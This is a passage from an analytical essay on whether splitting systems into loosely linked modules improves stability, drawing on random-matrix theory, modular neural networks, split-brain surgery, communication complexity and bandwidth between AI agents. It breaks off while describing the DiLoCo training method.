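But the proposal is for parts that still act together, so put the cross-links back at a fraction e of their normal strength. Each element now receives a squared push of 0.8 from its own half and 0.8e² from the other half, which gives

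squared radius = 0.8(1 + e²)

The system is stable if this is less than 1, so e must be less than 0.5. The halves can therefore still influence each other, but at less than half the normal strength. With more modules the limit is lower, about 0.17 for ten modules of 100.

The cut both sorted the links into groups and reduced the total amount of interaction, and either change could explain the gain in stability. We can separate the two effects by removing all the cross-links and doubling the number of links inside each half. Every element then has as many links as it had at the beginning, all within its own half. The radius is 0.2 × √(100 × 0.4), or 1.26, the same as before the cut, so the grouping alone has not improved stability.

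| Change to the 200-element system | Squared radius | Radius | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 1.26 | No |
| Remove all cross-links | 0.8 | 0.89 | Yes |
| Halve the strength of the cross-links | 1.0 | 1.00 | On the threshold |
| Keep a quarter of the cross-links at full strength | 1.0 | 1.00 | On the threshold |
| Multiply the strength of every link by 0.79 | 1.0 | 1.00 | On the threshold |
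| Move all the cross-links inside two halves of 100 | 1.6 | 1.26 | No |
| Move all the cross-links inside groups of 150 and 50 | 1.9 | 1.39 | No |

In this model, splitting a system makes it more stable only by reducing the total amount of interaction. Weakening every link by about a fifth, without dividing the system, stabilises it as much as halving the links between groups. An uneven split that keeps total interaction constant makes the system less stable, because members of the larger group have more links than before. By this measure, a company that reorganises its staff into departments is no more stable if everyone still has as many colleagues to respond to.

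There may still be good reasons to remove the links between groups first. If the work divides naturally between the groups, those links matter least to it, so a designer who has to give up some interaction would rather lose them. Grouping also contains damage, because if one of two unconnected halves becomes unstable, the other is unaffected. May's criterion doesn't capture this advantage, since under it the whole system is unstable if either half is.

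### When grouping helps by itself

The two-halves example assumes that the average effect of one element on another is zero. May suggested in 1972 that ecological communities would do better if their interactions were arranged in blocks, but later simulations gave conflicting results. Grilli, Rogers and Allesina (2016), in *Modularity and stability in ecological communities*, worked out why. They divided model communities of 1,000 species into two groups and moved links into or out of the groups while keeping the total number the same on average. They compared each community with a randomly arranged one that had the same mix of interactions.

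For two equal groups, the result depends on the average interaction:

- If it is zero or positive, modules have no effect on stability.
- If it is negative, so that species mostly harm one another, modules have a moderate stabilising effect. The effect is stronger when the two effects within a pair tend to oppose each other.

The second result has a statistical explanation. When links are scattered at random, some species happen to suffer more harm than others, and this adds to the variation that spreads the eigenvalues over a disk. Sorting the links into groups reduces this variation by making it more predictable which species harm which. Their theory implies that completely separating the groups would shrink the radius by about 10 percent in one of their typical cases, where a fifth of all possible links exist, the average strength equals the standard deviation, and the two effects within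 a pair are uncorrelated. That would not be enough to stabilize our 200-element system, which needs a reduction of 21 percent.

When the groups are unequal, the stabilising effect of modules shrinks and can reverse if the average interaction is negative, and modules make the community less stable if the average is zero or positive. When Grilli and colleagues added a realistic feature of food webs, in which larger species eat smaller ones, the benefit of modules practically vanished.

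The opposite arrangement, with more links between groups than within them, can be much less stable than having no group structure. For example, suppose there are two groups whose members suppress only members of the other group. If the first group grows slightly, it suppresses the second more, which then suppresses the first less, so the first grows further. Two teams of agents whose main job is to find fault with each other might have this problem, though nobody has shown that they do.

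Grilli and colleagues also tested real networks with artificial interaction strengths. In a high school contact network, the real pattern of contacts made the system easier to stabilise than a shuffled one when the average effect was negative, and harder when it was positive. To tell whether a system's structure stabilises it, one therefore has to know whether its members restrain or encourage one another, as well as who is connected to whom. Agents that readily accept each other's conclusions probably encourage one another, and in that case grouping them without removing links brings no benefit.

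Results from field studies are more favourable. *Networks as tools for defining emergent properties of microbiomes and their stability*, a review of research on microbial communities, finds strong agreement that high modularity is associated with stability, though one study found the opposite. The usual explanation is that a local disturbance is less likely to spread beyond its module. But each study covered a particular system, usually soil, and some used modularity itself as a measure of stability, which makes part of the agreement circular.

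### Strong links between stable modules

A designer might be able to keep strong links if stability does not depend on weak ones. Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine (2021), in *RNNs of RNNs*, show how to do this with recurrent neural networks, whose signals travel in loops. They are interested in the brain, where they think areas exchange too much feedback for Simon's near-decomposability to be a reasonable assumption. They also point out that joining two stable systems does not generally produce a stable one, as the two-element example in the previous section showed.

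Kozachkov and colleagues require each module to be contracting, which means that two copies given the same input converge exponentially fast even if they start in different states. Copies of a chaotic module would diverge. They also restrict the links between modules to a particular kind of negative feedback. In the simplest case, if a unit in module A raises a unit in module B with strength 3, the unit in B must lower the unit in A with strength 3. The two effects cancel, as in the opposed pairs that Thorne analysed, so the links can be as strong as the designer likes without making the system unstable.

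The general rule allows for modules that contract only under their own measure of distance, one that gives some directions of change more weight than others:

L_ij = B_ij − M_i⁻¹ B_jiᵀ M_j

Here L_ij is the table of effects that module j has on module i, M_i contains the weights in module i's measure of distance, and the raised T means that rows and columns are swapped. Training can set the numbers in every table B freely, because any values produce links that satisfy the rule. If the ordinary measure of distance works for every module, the M's drop out and the rule becomes that each pair of modules must have equal and opposite effects on each other.

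Links that run in only one direction, from earlier modules to later ones, also preserve contraction. Since the assembled network is contracting, it can serve as a module in a larger network, and this step can be repeated without limit. Of the results here, this comes closest to a method for growing a system without making it unstable. But it depends on controlling the exact strength of every return link, and the equations assume that signals arrive without delay.

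Kozachkov and colleagues tested whether networks with guaranteed stability could still do difficult tasks. The networks received images one pixel at a time and had to classify each image at the end. One task used handwritten digits with the pixels in a fixed but scrambled order, and a harder one used small colour photographs in ten categories. Their best network had 16 modules of 32 units. They set the links inside each module at random, checked that the module was contracting, and trained only the links between modules and those for input and output. The table compares this network's best accuracy with figures they collected from other work.

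| Network | Stability guarantee | Trained parameters | Scrambled digits | Colour photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kozachkov and colleagues' network | Yes | 130,000 | 96.9% | 65.7% |
| Lipschitz RNN, the previous best stable network | Yes | 134,000 | 96.3% | 64.2% |
| LSTM, an older standard recurrent design | No | 68,000 | 92.7% | 59.7% |
| Transformer, the design behind most language models | No | 500,000 | 97.9% | 62.2% |
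| S4, a design for long sequences | No | 7,900,000 | 98.7% | 91.1% |

The guarantee reduced accuracy only slightly on the digits. S4 was far more accurate on the photographs, but it had about 60 times as many parameters, so it's unclear how much of the gap is due to the guarantee. All of these networks are tiny compared with current language models, and the accuracy might not hold up at that size.

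In a control experiment with 24 modules, Kozachkov and colleagues trained the links between modules without the restriction, and accuracy on the scrambled digits fell from 96.7 to 47.0 percent. The restriction therefore helped this design to learn, but it is not necessary in general, because the LSTM reached 92.7 percent without such a restriction.

They also varied the number of modules. With 32 units in each, one module reached 37.1 percent accuracy on the scrambled digits, two reached 89.1 percent, and accuracy levelled off at about 97 percent as they added more. Much of the first jump must come from having links to train, since a single module had no trainable links between its units. A fairer comparison divided the same total of 352 units in different ways. One module of 352 and 88 modules of four both did poorly, while 44 modules of eight did best. This comparison still put larger modules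 at a disadvantage, because they can gain accuracy from having fewer internal links and the experiment left little room for that.

### Too separate and too mixed

Pradhan, Dasgupta and Sinha (2011), in *Modular organization enhances the robustness of attractor network dynamics*, also found the best results between the two extremes, but in a different kind of network. An attractor network stores patterns as states that it settles into. If it starts from a damaged or incomplete version of a pattern, it moves step by step towards the original, much as a person might recall a whole tune from a few notes. Each unit is either on or off, and repeatedly updates its state based on a weighted sum of the states of the units linked to it.

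Pradhan and colleagues mainly studied a network of 1,024 units in eight modules, with an average of 120 links per unit. They moved links from inside the modules to between them, keeping the average number per unit fixed. For each arrangement, they started the network from random states and recorded how often it settled on one of the stored patterns. Unlike May's criterion, this frequency measures how large a region of states leads to a stored pattern, and so how large a disturbance the pattern can survive.

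With too few links between modules, each module settled quickly on a pattern, but independently of the others. If the patterns were faces, one module might recall one person's forehead while another recalled someone else's chin. Pradhan and colleagues call this mixture a chimera. With links spread evenly over the whole network, the network often made a different error, settling on a blend of three stored patterns. Between these extremes, some modules settled first on their part of a pattern, and their links to the other modules then led those modules to settle on the rest of it.

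In the best arrangement, each unit had about 60 links within its own module and about 60 to other modules. Two units in the same module were still seven times as likely to be linked as two units in different modules, because there were seven times as many units outside each module as inside it. So the network was clearly modular, but half of the influence on every unit came from other modules, which is much more communication than the word "sparingly" suggests.

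Here, unlike in the two-halves example, grouping helped while the number of links stayed constant. But with only two stored patterns, the evenly connected network did just as well, because three-pattern blends cannot occur. With too many patterns, the network generated so many false resting states that modules stopped helping, although larger networks could store more patterns before this happened.

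Brains are more complicated because they have two kinds of connection. Excitatory neurons make others more active, and inhibitory neurons make them less active. In *Cell-type-specific modularity in E/I networks shapes dynamical regimes and computational capabilities*, Giannakakis, Buendía and colleagues (2026) varied how modular each kind of connection was while keeping the overall connection density fixed. Excitation and inhibition balanced on average across the whole network.

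Grouping the excitatory links while spreading the inhibitory ones evenly was enough to upset this balance locally. If one of two modules becomes slightly more active, its extra excitation stays mostly inside it, but its extra inhibition reaches both modules equally. That module therefore gains net excitation, the other gains net inhibition, and the difference between them grows. Mathematically, a single large eigenvalue appears outside the disk and grows with the gap between excitatory and inhibitory modularity.

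That eigenvalue changes how the network loses its stability. Giannakakis and colleagues rescaled all their networks to have the same largest eigenvalue and then increased it. If excitation was much more modular than inhibition, the network went from one resting state to two when the eigenvalue passed 4. Otherwise it kept a single resting state until the eigenvalue reached about 10.7, and then it became chaotic. Dividing a system can therefore replace one kind of instability with another, even if the number of links stays the same. Two resting states may be much easier to manage than chaos, because the network still settles into one of them.

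They then tested how well the networks could predict chaotic sequences, such as those generated by the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of air currents. They kept the connections inside each network fixed and trained only the readout that turned its activity into predictions. Fully chaotic networks did badly. The best networks had strongly modular excitation and fairly even inhibition, as parts of the cortex do, and were just past the point where a second resting state appears. The boundaries were not exactly where they should be in theory, because the theory describes infinitely large networks without input, while the simulated ones had as few as 300 neurons and received input during training. But the best performance was again close to a boundary, and moving these networks as far as possible from instability would have made their predictions worse.

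## What the two hemispheres of the brain show

The hemispheres of the human brain are two large modules joined by a limited channel. Each mainly senses and moves the opposite side of the body, and in most people the left one produces speech. The main link between them is the corpus callosum, a thick band of the long fibres (axons) that carry electrical pulses from one neuron to others. Surgeons sometimes cut it to treat epilepsy, which lets researchers compare brains with the link intact, partly cut and completely cut.

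The corpus callosum, which connects the two halves of the cortex, has about 250 million axons, as Fernandez (2025) reports in *New findings in split-brain science*. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has roughly 16 billion neurons, so only about one cortical neuron in 64 sends an axon to the other hemisphere. The total capacity is still large. If each axon carried one bit per second, which is only a rough guess, the corpus callosum would carry 250 million bits per second, compared with a few tens for speech.

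Signals cross between the hemispheres at different speeds. Wider axons carry them faster, as do axons wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation. *Deficit of corpus callosum axons, reduced axon diameter and decreased area* reports that in people without autism, 22 percent of the axons between prefrontal areas are wider than about a thousandth of a millimetre, compared with about 40 percent of those between areas for movement and touch. Ocklenburg, El Basbasse and colleagues (2023), in *Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals*, cite an estimate that a signal takes more than 25 milliseconds to travel along an average insulated axon between the temporal lobes, at the sides of the head. Over a path of 15 centimetres, that is less than 6 metres per second.

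### Why larger brains save on long connections

If a brain doubles in length, width and height and has eight times as many neurons, its long axons are twice as long, so signals take twice as long to cross. To keep the delay the same, each insulated axon would have to be about twice as wide. It would then have four times the cross-section and, because it is also twice as long, eight times the volume. If the same share of neurons send such axons, there are also eight times as many of them, so the long connections need 64 times the space in a brain with only eight times the volume. The brain would have to expand to hold them, which would lengthen them again.

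Wider axons also use more energy, and communication already accounts for four-fifths of the human cortex's energy use. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its pulses only about 40 percent faster. This is close to the textbook rule for axons without myelin, but myelinated axons gain more speed from the same widening.

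*Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* reports that most callosal axons are about as wide in large species as in small ones, and that large brains add only a few thick ones. Signals therefore take longer to cross larger brains. An elephant's brain is five million times as large as a honeybee's, and signals take more than 100 times as long to cross it. The corpus callosum also grows more slowly than the brain as a whole, according to *Topography of the Chimpanzee Corpus Callosum*. Although thin axons and a relatively small callosum limit the volume of wiring, it still takes up a growing share of the brain as brains get larger.

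The neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Scientific American that this problem explains why larger brains have more specialised areas. A cow has about 100 times as many neurons as a mouse and could not connect them as thoroughly, so its brain has densely linked groups with few direct connections between distant ones. Larger brains are therefore more modular, much as the proposal recommends, but the difficulty of wiring more neurons together is enough to explain this, whether or not a more densely connected brain would be unstable.

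Having fewer long connections may also make a brain less capable. In one imaging study, people whose brain areas communicated through fewer intermediate areas tended to have higher IQs. In another, of 29 people, those with the fastest and most direct communication between brain areas had the best working memory. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a few long connections can matter a great deal.

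### Ringo's conjecture

In 1994 James Ringo and his colleagues conjectured that the crossing delay also explains why the hemispheres do different jobs. If a task needed ten successive crossings, the crossings alone would take at least 250 milliseconds, about as long as a person takes to react to a light. A network inside one hemisphere avoids most of that delay. Natural selection should therefore favour keeping urgent tasks in one hemisphere, and more strongly in larger brains because their connecting axons are longer.

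Ocklenburg and colleagues tested this prediction on 28 mammal species, using preference for the left or right limb as a sign of specialisation. Before collecting the data, they registered the predictions that species with larger brains would have fewer individuals without a preference, more that favoured the left and more that favoured the right. Only the prediction about right preferences proved correct. The share without a preference had no detectable relation to brain size, and left preferences became rarer as brains got larger. Neuron counts for 17 of the species showed the same pattern, but they add little because they were almost perfectly correlated with brain mass.

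The conjecture predicts more specialisation but not its direction, so the lack of an effect on animals without a preference is the strongest evidence against it. Ocklenburg and colleagues suggest that social animals may benefit from favouring the same side as others of their species. Humans may also account for much of the trend, since they have the largest brains in the sample and about 90 percent of them are right-handed. Limb preference is a crude measure of specialisation, and *Imaging evolution of the primate brain* notes that nobody has yet compared functional specialisation comprehensively across primates. The relatively small corpus callosum of great apes fits Ringo's conjecture, but it also fits the simpler idea that long axons require too many resources.

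Even if Ringo was right, his conjecture explains why the two halves of the brain specialise, not why there are two. The brain has two halves because of the body plan. Most animals have matching left and right sides, and so do their nervous systems, including the tiny brain of a honeybee. This division is much older than large brains, so it can't have begun as a way to prevent instability caused by growth.

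The history of the connection between the hemispheres doesn't support that idea either. The corpus callosum evolved only in placental mammals, the group that includes humans. In marsupials, most signals between the hemispheres pass through a different bundle, the anterior commissure, and birds have connections that differ in extent and layout. Our ancestors' hemispheres were already separate when they gained this large new connection, and had not formed by the splitting of a single undivided brain.

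### Cutting the channel to stop seizures

Surgery is a more direct test, because it changes the coupling in an existing brain. A seizure is close to instability in the strict sense, since abnormal activity in one group of neurons spreads to others and grows instead of dying away. If a seizure involves both hemispheres, the person may suddenly fall, which doctors call a drop attack. When drugs fail and surgeons cannot remove the tissue where the seizures start, they may cut the corpus callosum, an operation called a callosotomy.

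Wu, Ou and colleagues (2023), in *Long‐term follow‐up seizure outcomes after corpus callosotomy*, combined 49 studies with 1,644 patients followed for at least a year. Only about 12 percent of the patients became free of all seizures. In the studies that reported on drop attacks, about 62 percent stopped having them. A complete cut of the corpus callosum stopped drop attacks in about 72 percent of patients, compared with 57 percent for a cut through the front part only. Most of the studies were small, their results varied widely, and Wu and colleagues rate the quality of the evidence as low to moderate.

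The benefit of cutting the corpus callosum depends on whether a seizure spreads. *Corpus callosotomy in the treatment of medically intractable secondarily generalized seizures*, an older review by Spencer and Spencer of results from four North American centres, reports that 70 to 80 percent of patients gained control of seizures that had spread to both hemispheres. A complete cut controlled complex partial seizures, which start in one area and impair awareness, in only 25 to 50 percent of the patients at Yale. In most of the series, about a quarter of patients had more intense partial seizures than before.

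More recent figures are less favourable. *Comparison of magnetic resonance‐guided laser interstitial thermal therapy corpus callosum ablation* reports that two of 32 patients became free of all seizures. One-year results were available for 25 patients with atonic seizures, in which the muscles suddenly go limp. Five no longer had these seizures, twelve had fewer than half as many as before, and eight had not improved. Of 14 patients with tonic–clonic seizures, which cause convulsions, only five had fewer than half as many as before, and none was free of them.

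We would expect these results if the cut contains a disturbance without curing the part of the brain that produces it. A group of neurons that amplifies its own activity will still do so after its connections to the other side are cut. In the two-halves example, separating the halves both protected them from each other and made each one stable. By the strictest measure, a callosotomy achieves that stability in about one patient in eight. Containment is still very valuable for patients who used to fall without warning.

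Partial seizures may have become more intense in some patients because the surgery cut connections that had restrained them. Many callosal axons act on inhibitory neurons, so activity in one hemisphere can reduce activity in the other, and a surgeon cannot cut only the connections that spread seizures. If so, some links between modules were keeping a disturbance small, like the opposed pairs in Thorne's analysis. But some patients may simply have been more aware of their seizures. Spencer and Spencer report that partial seizures sometimes frightened patients who were now conscious during them.

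### What the patients lose

In the studies that Wu and colleagues combined, about 12 percent of patients had an acute disconnection syndrome after callosotomy, and almost all of them recovered within months. Roger Sperry, who began studying callosotomy patients with Michael Gazzaniga in the 1960s, believed that the operation left verbal intelligence, established coordination and personality undamaged. Lasting losses appear when an experimenter gives information to only one hemisphere.

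Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) describe a classic example in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*. The word "hot" appears on a patient's left, where only the right hemisphere sees it, and "dog" appears on the right. The patient reports seeing only "dog", but draws a fire with the left hand. Each hemisphere understood its own word, but the patient never mentions a hot dog.

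Their own experiments compared four patients. Surgeons had cut the corpus callosum completely in three of them, but the fourth, known as BT, still had about one centimetre of it at the back. Each task came in two versions, one that a single hemisphere could do and one that needed information from the other hemisphere. The table gives the combined scores of the three patients with complete cuts, although only two of them did the finger-counting task.

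| Task | Needs both hemispheres | Complete cut | BT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count fingers shown on the right | No | 7 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Count fingers shown on the left | Yes | 2 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Feel a touch and show its place on the same hand | No | 36 of 38 | 10 of 10 |
| Feel a touch and show its place on the other hand | Yes | 7 of 41 | 10 of 10 |
| Name an object held in the right hand | No | 15 of 16 | 5 of 5 |
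| Name an object held in the left hand | Yes | 4 of 11 | 4 of 5 |

One of the patients with a complete cut, TJ, said that she felt nothing when the experimenters put an object in her left hand. Her sense of touch was intact, because she could locate touches on that hand perfectly when she answered with the same hand. When she tried to copy patterns of coloured blocks with her right hand, she couldn't arrange four blocks in a square, and she blamed her eyesight. Her left hand then got five of six patterns right. Her explanation was sincere but wrong, and it came from the speaking hemisphere, which had no access to the hemisphere that could do the task.

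Most of the tests had few trials, and the experimenters stopped some early to spare the patients frustration. Results also varied between patients. NR, another patient with a complete cut, could copy the block patterns with either hand, perhaps because he had practised similar tasks or because both of his hemispheres had the skill.

Cutting the connection between the hemispheres does more harm if they had learned to depend on each other. Spencer and Spencer describe four patients with damage to the right hemisphere who did much worse on non-verbal intelligence tests after surgery, probably because the left hemisphere had been compensating for the damage. Language also suffered when one hemisphere controlled speech and the other controlled the dominant hand. Between 7 and 11 percent of patients declined in attention or memory. The hemispheres had developed together, and parts of a system that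 developed separately might not depend on each other in the same way.

### One mind or two

Under Hobson's test, a brain contains two minds if both halves would go on pursuing something after every connection between them was cut. After a complete callosotomy, each hemisphere can perceive, choose a response and move a hand, which suggests two minds. But surgeons usually leave other connections in place, including the anterior commissure and pathways deep in the brain, and the hemispheres still share a body.

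In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues argued that split-brain patients have divided perception but undivided consciousness. Their patients could respond with either hand to objects on either side, which the classic account says should be impossible. Defenders of that account, including Gazzaniga and the neurologist Lukas Volz, replied that the hemispheres can exchange cues outside the brain. For example, one hemisphere might start a movement, and the other might see or feel it and guess the answer.

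The three patients with complete cuts in the study by Bekir and colleagues behaved as the classic account predicts, though Gazzaniga and Volz co-wrote the study, so it does not come from a neutral party. The results count against Pinto's claim that either hand can respond to anything. But a failure to share information doesn't prove that there are two conscious minds, because one mind might have poor access to some of what its brain perceives.

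Evidence about the remaining pathways is also mixed. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity*, a study of six callosotomy patients, found that activity in basic sensory networks often still appeared on both sides, but activity in networks for more complex thought was often on only one. Researchers who simulated a cut in healthy brains, in work presented to the Cognitive Neuroscience Society (2025), concluded that the deeper connections are not enough to sustain widespread cooperation between the hemispheres.

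Jørgensen and colleagues propose testing whether a group's behaviour can be predicted by treating it as one rational agent. For a split-brain patient, the result depends on the situation. The prediction works well enough at a dinner table, where the patient's eyes move and both hemispheres see the same plate, but it fails in the laboratory when one hemisphere sees "hot" and the other sees "dog". Parts with a poor direct connection may still act together if they can observe the same surroundings.

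### One centimetre of fibres

BT's surgeon meant to cut the whole corpus callosum but stopped because a nearby artery was becoming congested. The remaining centimetre is part of the splenium, the rear section, which neuroscientists usually associate with vision. Bekir and colleagues therefore expected BT to share what he saw between his hemispheres but not what he touched. But he had no detectable problem with sight, touch, language or block patterns.

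Brain scans show the same pattern as the behaviour. Santander, Bekir and colleagues, in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, found that patients with partial cuts, including one with only this centimetre of the corpus callosum left, still had widespread coordination between the hemispheres, while in patients with complete cuts it had largely broken down. The ability to act as one brain therefore seems far from proportional to the number of fibres. There may be a threshold below which integration fails quickly.

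Time since surgery may matter as much as the number of fibres left. BT was first tested about six years after surgery. Other patients who kept only the splenium showed some disconnection when tested within two to six months, although at least one may also have had fewer fibres left. Fernandez reports signs that BT's brain had developed unusual routes from the front to the back, possibly crossing through the remaining strip. Miller, one of the researchers, suspects that such reorganisation happens in the first year, but nobody scanned BT during that time. People born without a corpus callosum often have no disconnection syndrome, presumably because their brains develop other routes from the beginning.

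The cut reduced BT's drop seizures by 98 percent, while the remaining fibres kept his hemispheres working together. His case may be the best single piece of evidence for loose coupling in the brain, but he is only one patient. The other three had reductions of 100, 100 and 20 percent, so a centimetre of fibres doesn't determine how well the operation works. Complete cuts also had a higher success rate in Wu and colleagues' analysis, which suggests that a partial connection is enough for seizures to spread in some patients.

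The tasks required very little communication between the hemispheres. To report which of five fingers the experimenter touched, one hemisphere has to send the other about 2.3 bits, and the tests did not measure how quickly the answer arrived. The scans measured whether areas became active together, not how much information passed between them. BT's remaining connection could be too narrow for tasks more demanding than the ones he was given.

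A one-centimetre section of the corpus callosum is also not a very narrow channel. The whole structure is about seven centimetres long, so one centimetre would contain about 35 million axons if they were evenly spread. At the earlier guess of one bit per axon per second, those axons could carry hundreds of thousands of times as much information as speech.

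## How much information the parts must exchange

BT's hemispheres had to exchange only a few bits in the laboratory. Other tasks need far more, and for some of them no choice of messages can reduce the amount. The computer scientist Andrew Yao started the study of these minimum amounts, called communication complexity, in 1979. In the simplest case, two people each hold n bits and want to answer a question that depends on both sets. Only the bits they send each other are counted, not the calculations each does alone. They never need much more than n bits, because one of them can always send everything she has.

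### Comparing files and matching calendars

Suppose two engineers in different cities each have a million-bit file and want to know whether the files are identical. If they must always be right, they have to exchange about a million bits in the worst case. With fewer, two different files would sometimes produce the same messages, so the engineers could not tell a matching pair from a mismatched one.

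The engineers can send far fewer bits if they accept a small risk of error. The first engineer reads her file as one enormous number and divides it by a random prime below 2 to the power 32. She sends the prime and the remainder, which take 64 bits, and her colleague does the same division with his file. Identical files always leave the same remainder, and different files do so only if the prime divides the difference between the two numbers. That difference has at most a million prime factors, and there are about 203 million primes to choose from, so the risk of a wrong answer is less than 1 in 200. A second prime reduces it to less than 1 in 40,000. The number of bits grows only with the logarithm of n, so files a thousand times as long would need only about 20 more.

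Now suppose that each engineer has a calendar with one bit per day, set to 1 if the engineer is free, and they want to know whether they share a free day. Randomness hardly helps, and in the worst case the number of bits they must exchange grows in proportion to the number of days. The remainder test works because a difference anywhere in the file will probably change the remainder, but a shared free day has no such effect on a short summary of either calendar. Learning that the first 999 days don't match also gives no information about the thousandth. The problem is easier if both engineers are nearly always busy, because one can send a short list of free days.

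The number of bits the engineers must exchange also depends on how precise the answer must be. They can estimate what share of the bits differ by comparing 10,000 randomly chosen positions, which usually gives an answer within one percentage point, however long the files are. But to count the differences between two files of a million bits each to within about a thousand, they need to exchange a number of bits proportional to the length of the files.

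A designer who divides a system has to know which questions will need information from more than one part. Two modules can check that they have the same plan by exchanging little information, but they may have to exchange nearly everything they know to find a rare combination of facts when each module holds half of it. These are worst cases, and real modules often know in advance where to look.

With more than two parts, the total also depends on which parts must communicate with each other. Anand (2025), in *Coordination Requires Simplification*, claims that the minimum grows with the square of the number of agents. He estimates that four diners splitting a restaurant bill must exchange about 110 bits if they consider who ate what and what is fair, while eight diners who also consider diets and incomes must exchange about 1,210. He argues that this is far more than people can hold in working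 memory, so they settle for a simpler rule, such as splitting the bill evenly.

The total grows with the square of the number of agents because Anand assumes that every pair must reconcile its aims separately. If 100 agents each have two objectives and want a precision of 1 percent, his formula requires about 164,000 bits for the pairs alone (he gives 76,000, which doesn't follow from the formula). But if each agent sent the same description of its aims once, to a coordinator, the coordinator would receive about 3,300 bits, and the total would grow in proportion to the number of agents. Anand replies that a hierarchy moves the coordination problem up a level. That may be true, but it doesn't make quadratic growth the minimum. His point about simpler rules is more useful, since parts that can't exchange enough information may replace their task with an easier one.

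### The minimum for control

Stability sets a separate requirement for how much information the parts must exchange. Suppose that one module can measure an error and another can correct it, and that the error grows by a factor of 1.5 at every step if uncorrected. If the second module has located the error only to within a range one metre wide, that range will be 1.5 metres wide a step later. One bit from the first module, indicating which half of the range contains the error, reduces the width to 0.75 metres, and the second module can aim its correction at the middle of that half. If the first module sends one bit at every step, the uncertainty shrinks by a quarter each time.

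A message of R bits can divide the range into 2^R pieces. The error grows by a factor of 1.5 at each step, so the uncertainty shrinks only if 2^R is greater than 1.5, which means R must exceed 0.585. R can be a fraction because it is an average over steps, and the modules need not communicate at every step. For example, three bits every five steps, or 0.6 bits per step, are just enough, because the error grows by a factor of 7.6 in five steps and three bits divide the range by eight.

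Control theorists proved around the year 2000 that no method of coding can do better. Their result, the data-rate theorem, covers systems with any number of growing patterns:

R > Σ log₂|λᵢ|

Here λᵢ is the factor by which pattern i grows in one step, and the sum includes only patterns that grow. If one pattern grows by a factor of 1.5 per step and another by a factor of 2, the channel must carry more than 0.585 + 1 = 1.585 bits per step.

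A channel that barely satisfies the theorem would be of little practical use, because the error would stay bounded but few machines could tolerate its size. Suppose that new disturbances add a metre to the range at every step. With two bits per step, the range is never wider than 1.6 metres once it has settled, and with one bit per step it reaches 4 metres. With three bits every five steps, it reaches about 260 metres before each message.

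We can apply the theorem to May's random systems by using the circular law to estimate their growing patterns. The unstable 200-element system from earlier has about 11 such patterns, and an outside controller would need about 1.7 bits per unit of time to hold it steady. With 400 elements and the same kind of links, there are about 65 growing patterns, and the controller would need about 30 bits per unit of time, roughly eighteen times as much. These figures assume that the controller sees every element, can push against every growing pattern and acts without delay. Several controllers that each see only part of the system may need more.

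If the modules and their links already form a stable system, as they do below May's threshold, the modules need no channel for stability, and the task alone determines how much they must exchange. If one module is unstable and relies on another to stabilize it, the channel between them needs at least the capacity the data-rate theorem requires, however simple the task.

### Text and internal vectors

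AI agents usually exchange text, which language models produce as tokens (words or pieces of words). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most 16.6 bits. The model represents each token internally as a vector, a list of numbers that can hold much more information. The table compares some capacities, assuming sixteen-bit numbers.

| What one system sends another | Maximum number of bits |
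|---|---|
| One token | 16.6 |
| A message of 1,000 tokens | 16,600 |
| One internal vector of 8,192 numbers | 131,000 |
| The cache for 1,000 tokens in an 80-layer model of that width | about 2.6 billion |
| All the weights of a model with 10 billion parameters | 160 billion |

The cache holds intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them for every new token. Its size varies with the design, and the figure in the table is typical of a large open model from 2024.

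Most text is predictable, so it gives a good reader much less information than the maximum it could carry. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) reports that an ordinary model with 10 billion parameters reached a loss of 2.09 on web text, or about 3 bits per token. A 1,000-token message would convey only about 3,000 bits to a reader that predicts text this well.

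An internal vector may convey even less. If the receiver has the same model and has read the same text, it could calculate the vector itself, so the vector's 131,000 bits give it no new information, though receiving them can save computation. If the sender has read something the receiver has not, the vector may convey details that a short written summary leaves out.

The receiver must also be able to interpret the vector. In a comment on Ngo's essay, Hobson ranks pairs of AIs by how much they share, from exact copies to networks with a common ancestor to networks with different architectures. Exact copies can use each other's vectors directly, but networks with different architectures usually need a trained translator.

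Several groups tested such exchanges in 2025. Vignav Ramesh and Kenneth Li paused one model partway through its layers, combined its vector with one from another model, and let it continue. In the best case, accuracy was 27 percent higher than when the models exchanged text, and the method used less than a quarter of the computation. Cache-to-Cache trains a small network to translate one model's cache for another. It was about 3 to 5 percent more accurate than exchanging text and took roughly half the time. In LatentMAS, agents pass on their caches without extra training. Its developers report up to 14.6 percent higher accuracy, 71 to 84 percent fewer output tokens, and answers about four times as fast.

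These gains in computation and time require much more bandwidth. An agent that sends its cache instead of a message may send over 100,000 times as many bits, though this matters little when both models run on the same machine. The largest accuracy figures are also best cases, from models well below the frontier. Still, the experiments suggest that text sometimes carries too little information, which counts against the proposal that modules should communicate sparingly. People also can't read the vectors, so they can no longer check what the agents send each other.

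### Training with occasional averaging

Training provides better measurements of how little communication is enough, because researchers can change how often the parts communicate and see how much worse the model becomes. In the standard method, data-parallel training, each of several workers has a complete copy of the model. Each worker is a group of chips, perhaps a whole data centre. It processes different text from the others and calculates a gradient, which indicates how to change every weight to reduce the loss. The workers average their gradients after every step, so their copies stay identical. For a model with 10 billion parameters, each worker sends about 160 billion bits per step. The whole corpus callosum would take more than ten minutes to send that much, at the earlier guess of its capacity.

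In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, in which the workers average much less often:

1. All workers start with the same shared model.
2. Each worker trains its copy alone for H steps, using its own text and an ordinary optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights.
3. Each worker subtracts its new weights from the shared model's weights, and the workers average these differences.
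4. A second, "outer" optimiser treats the average difference as if it were a gradient and updates the shared model.
5. Every worker replaces its copy with the updated model, and the cycle starts again.

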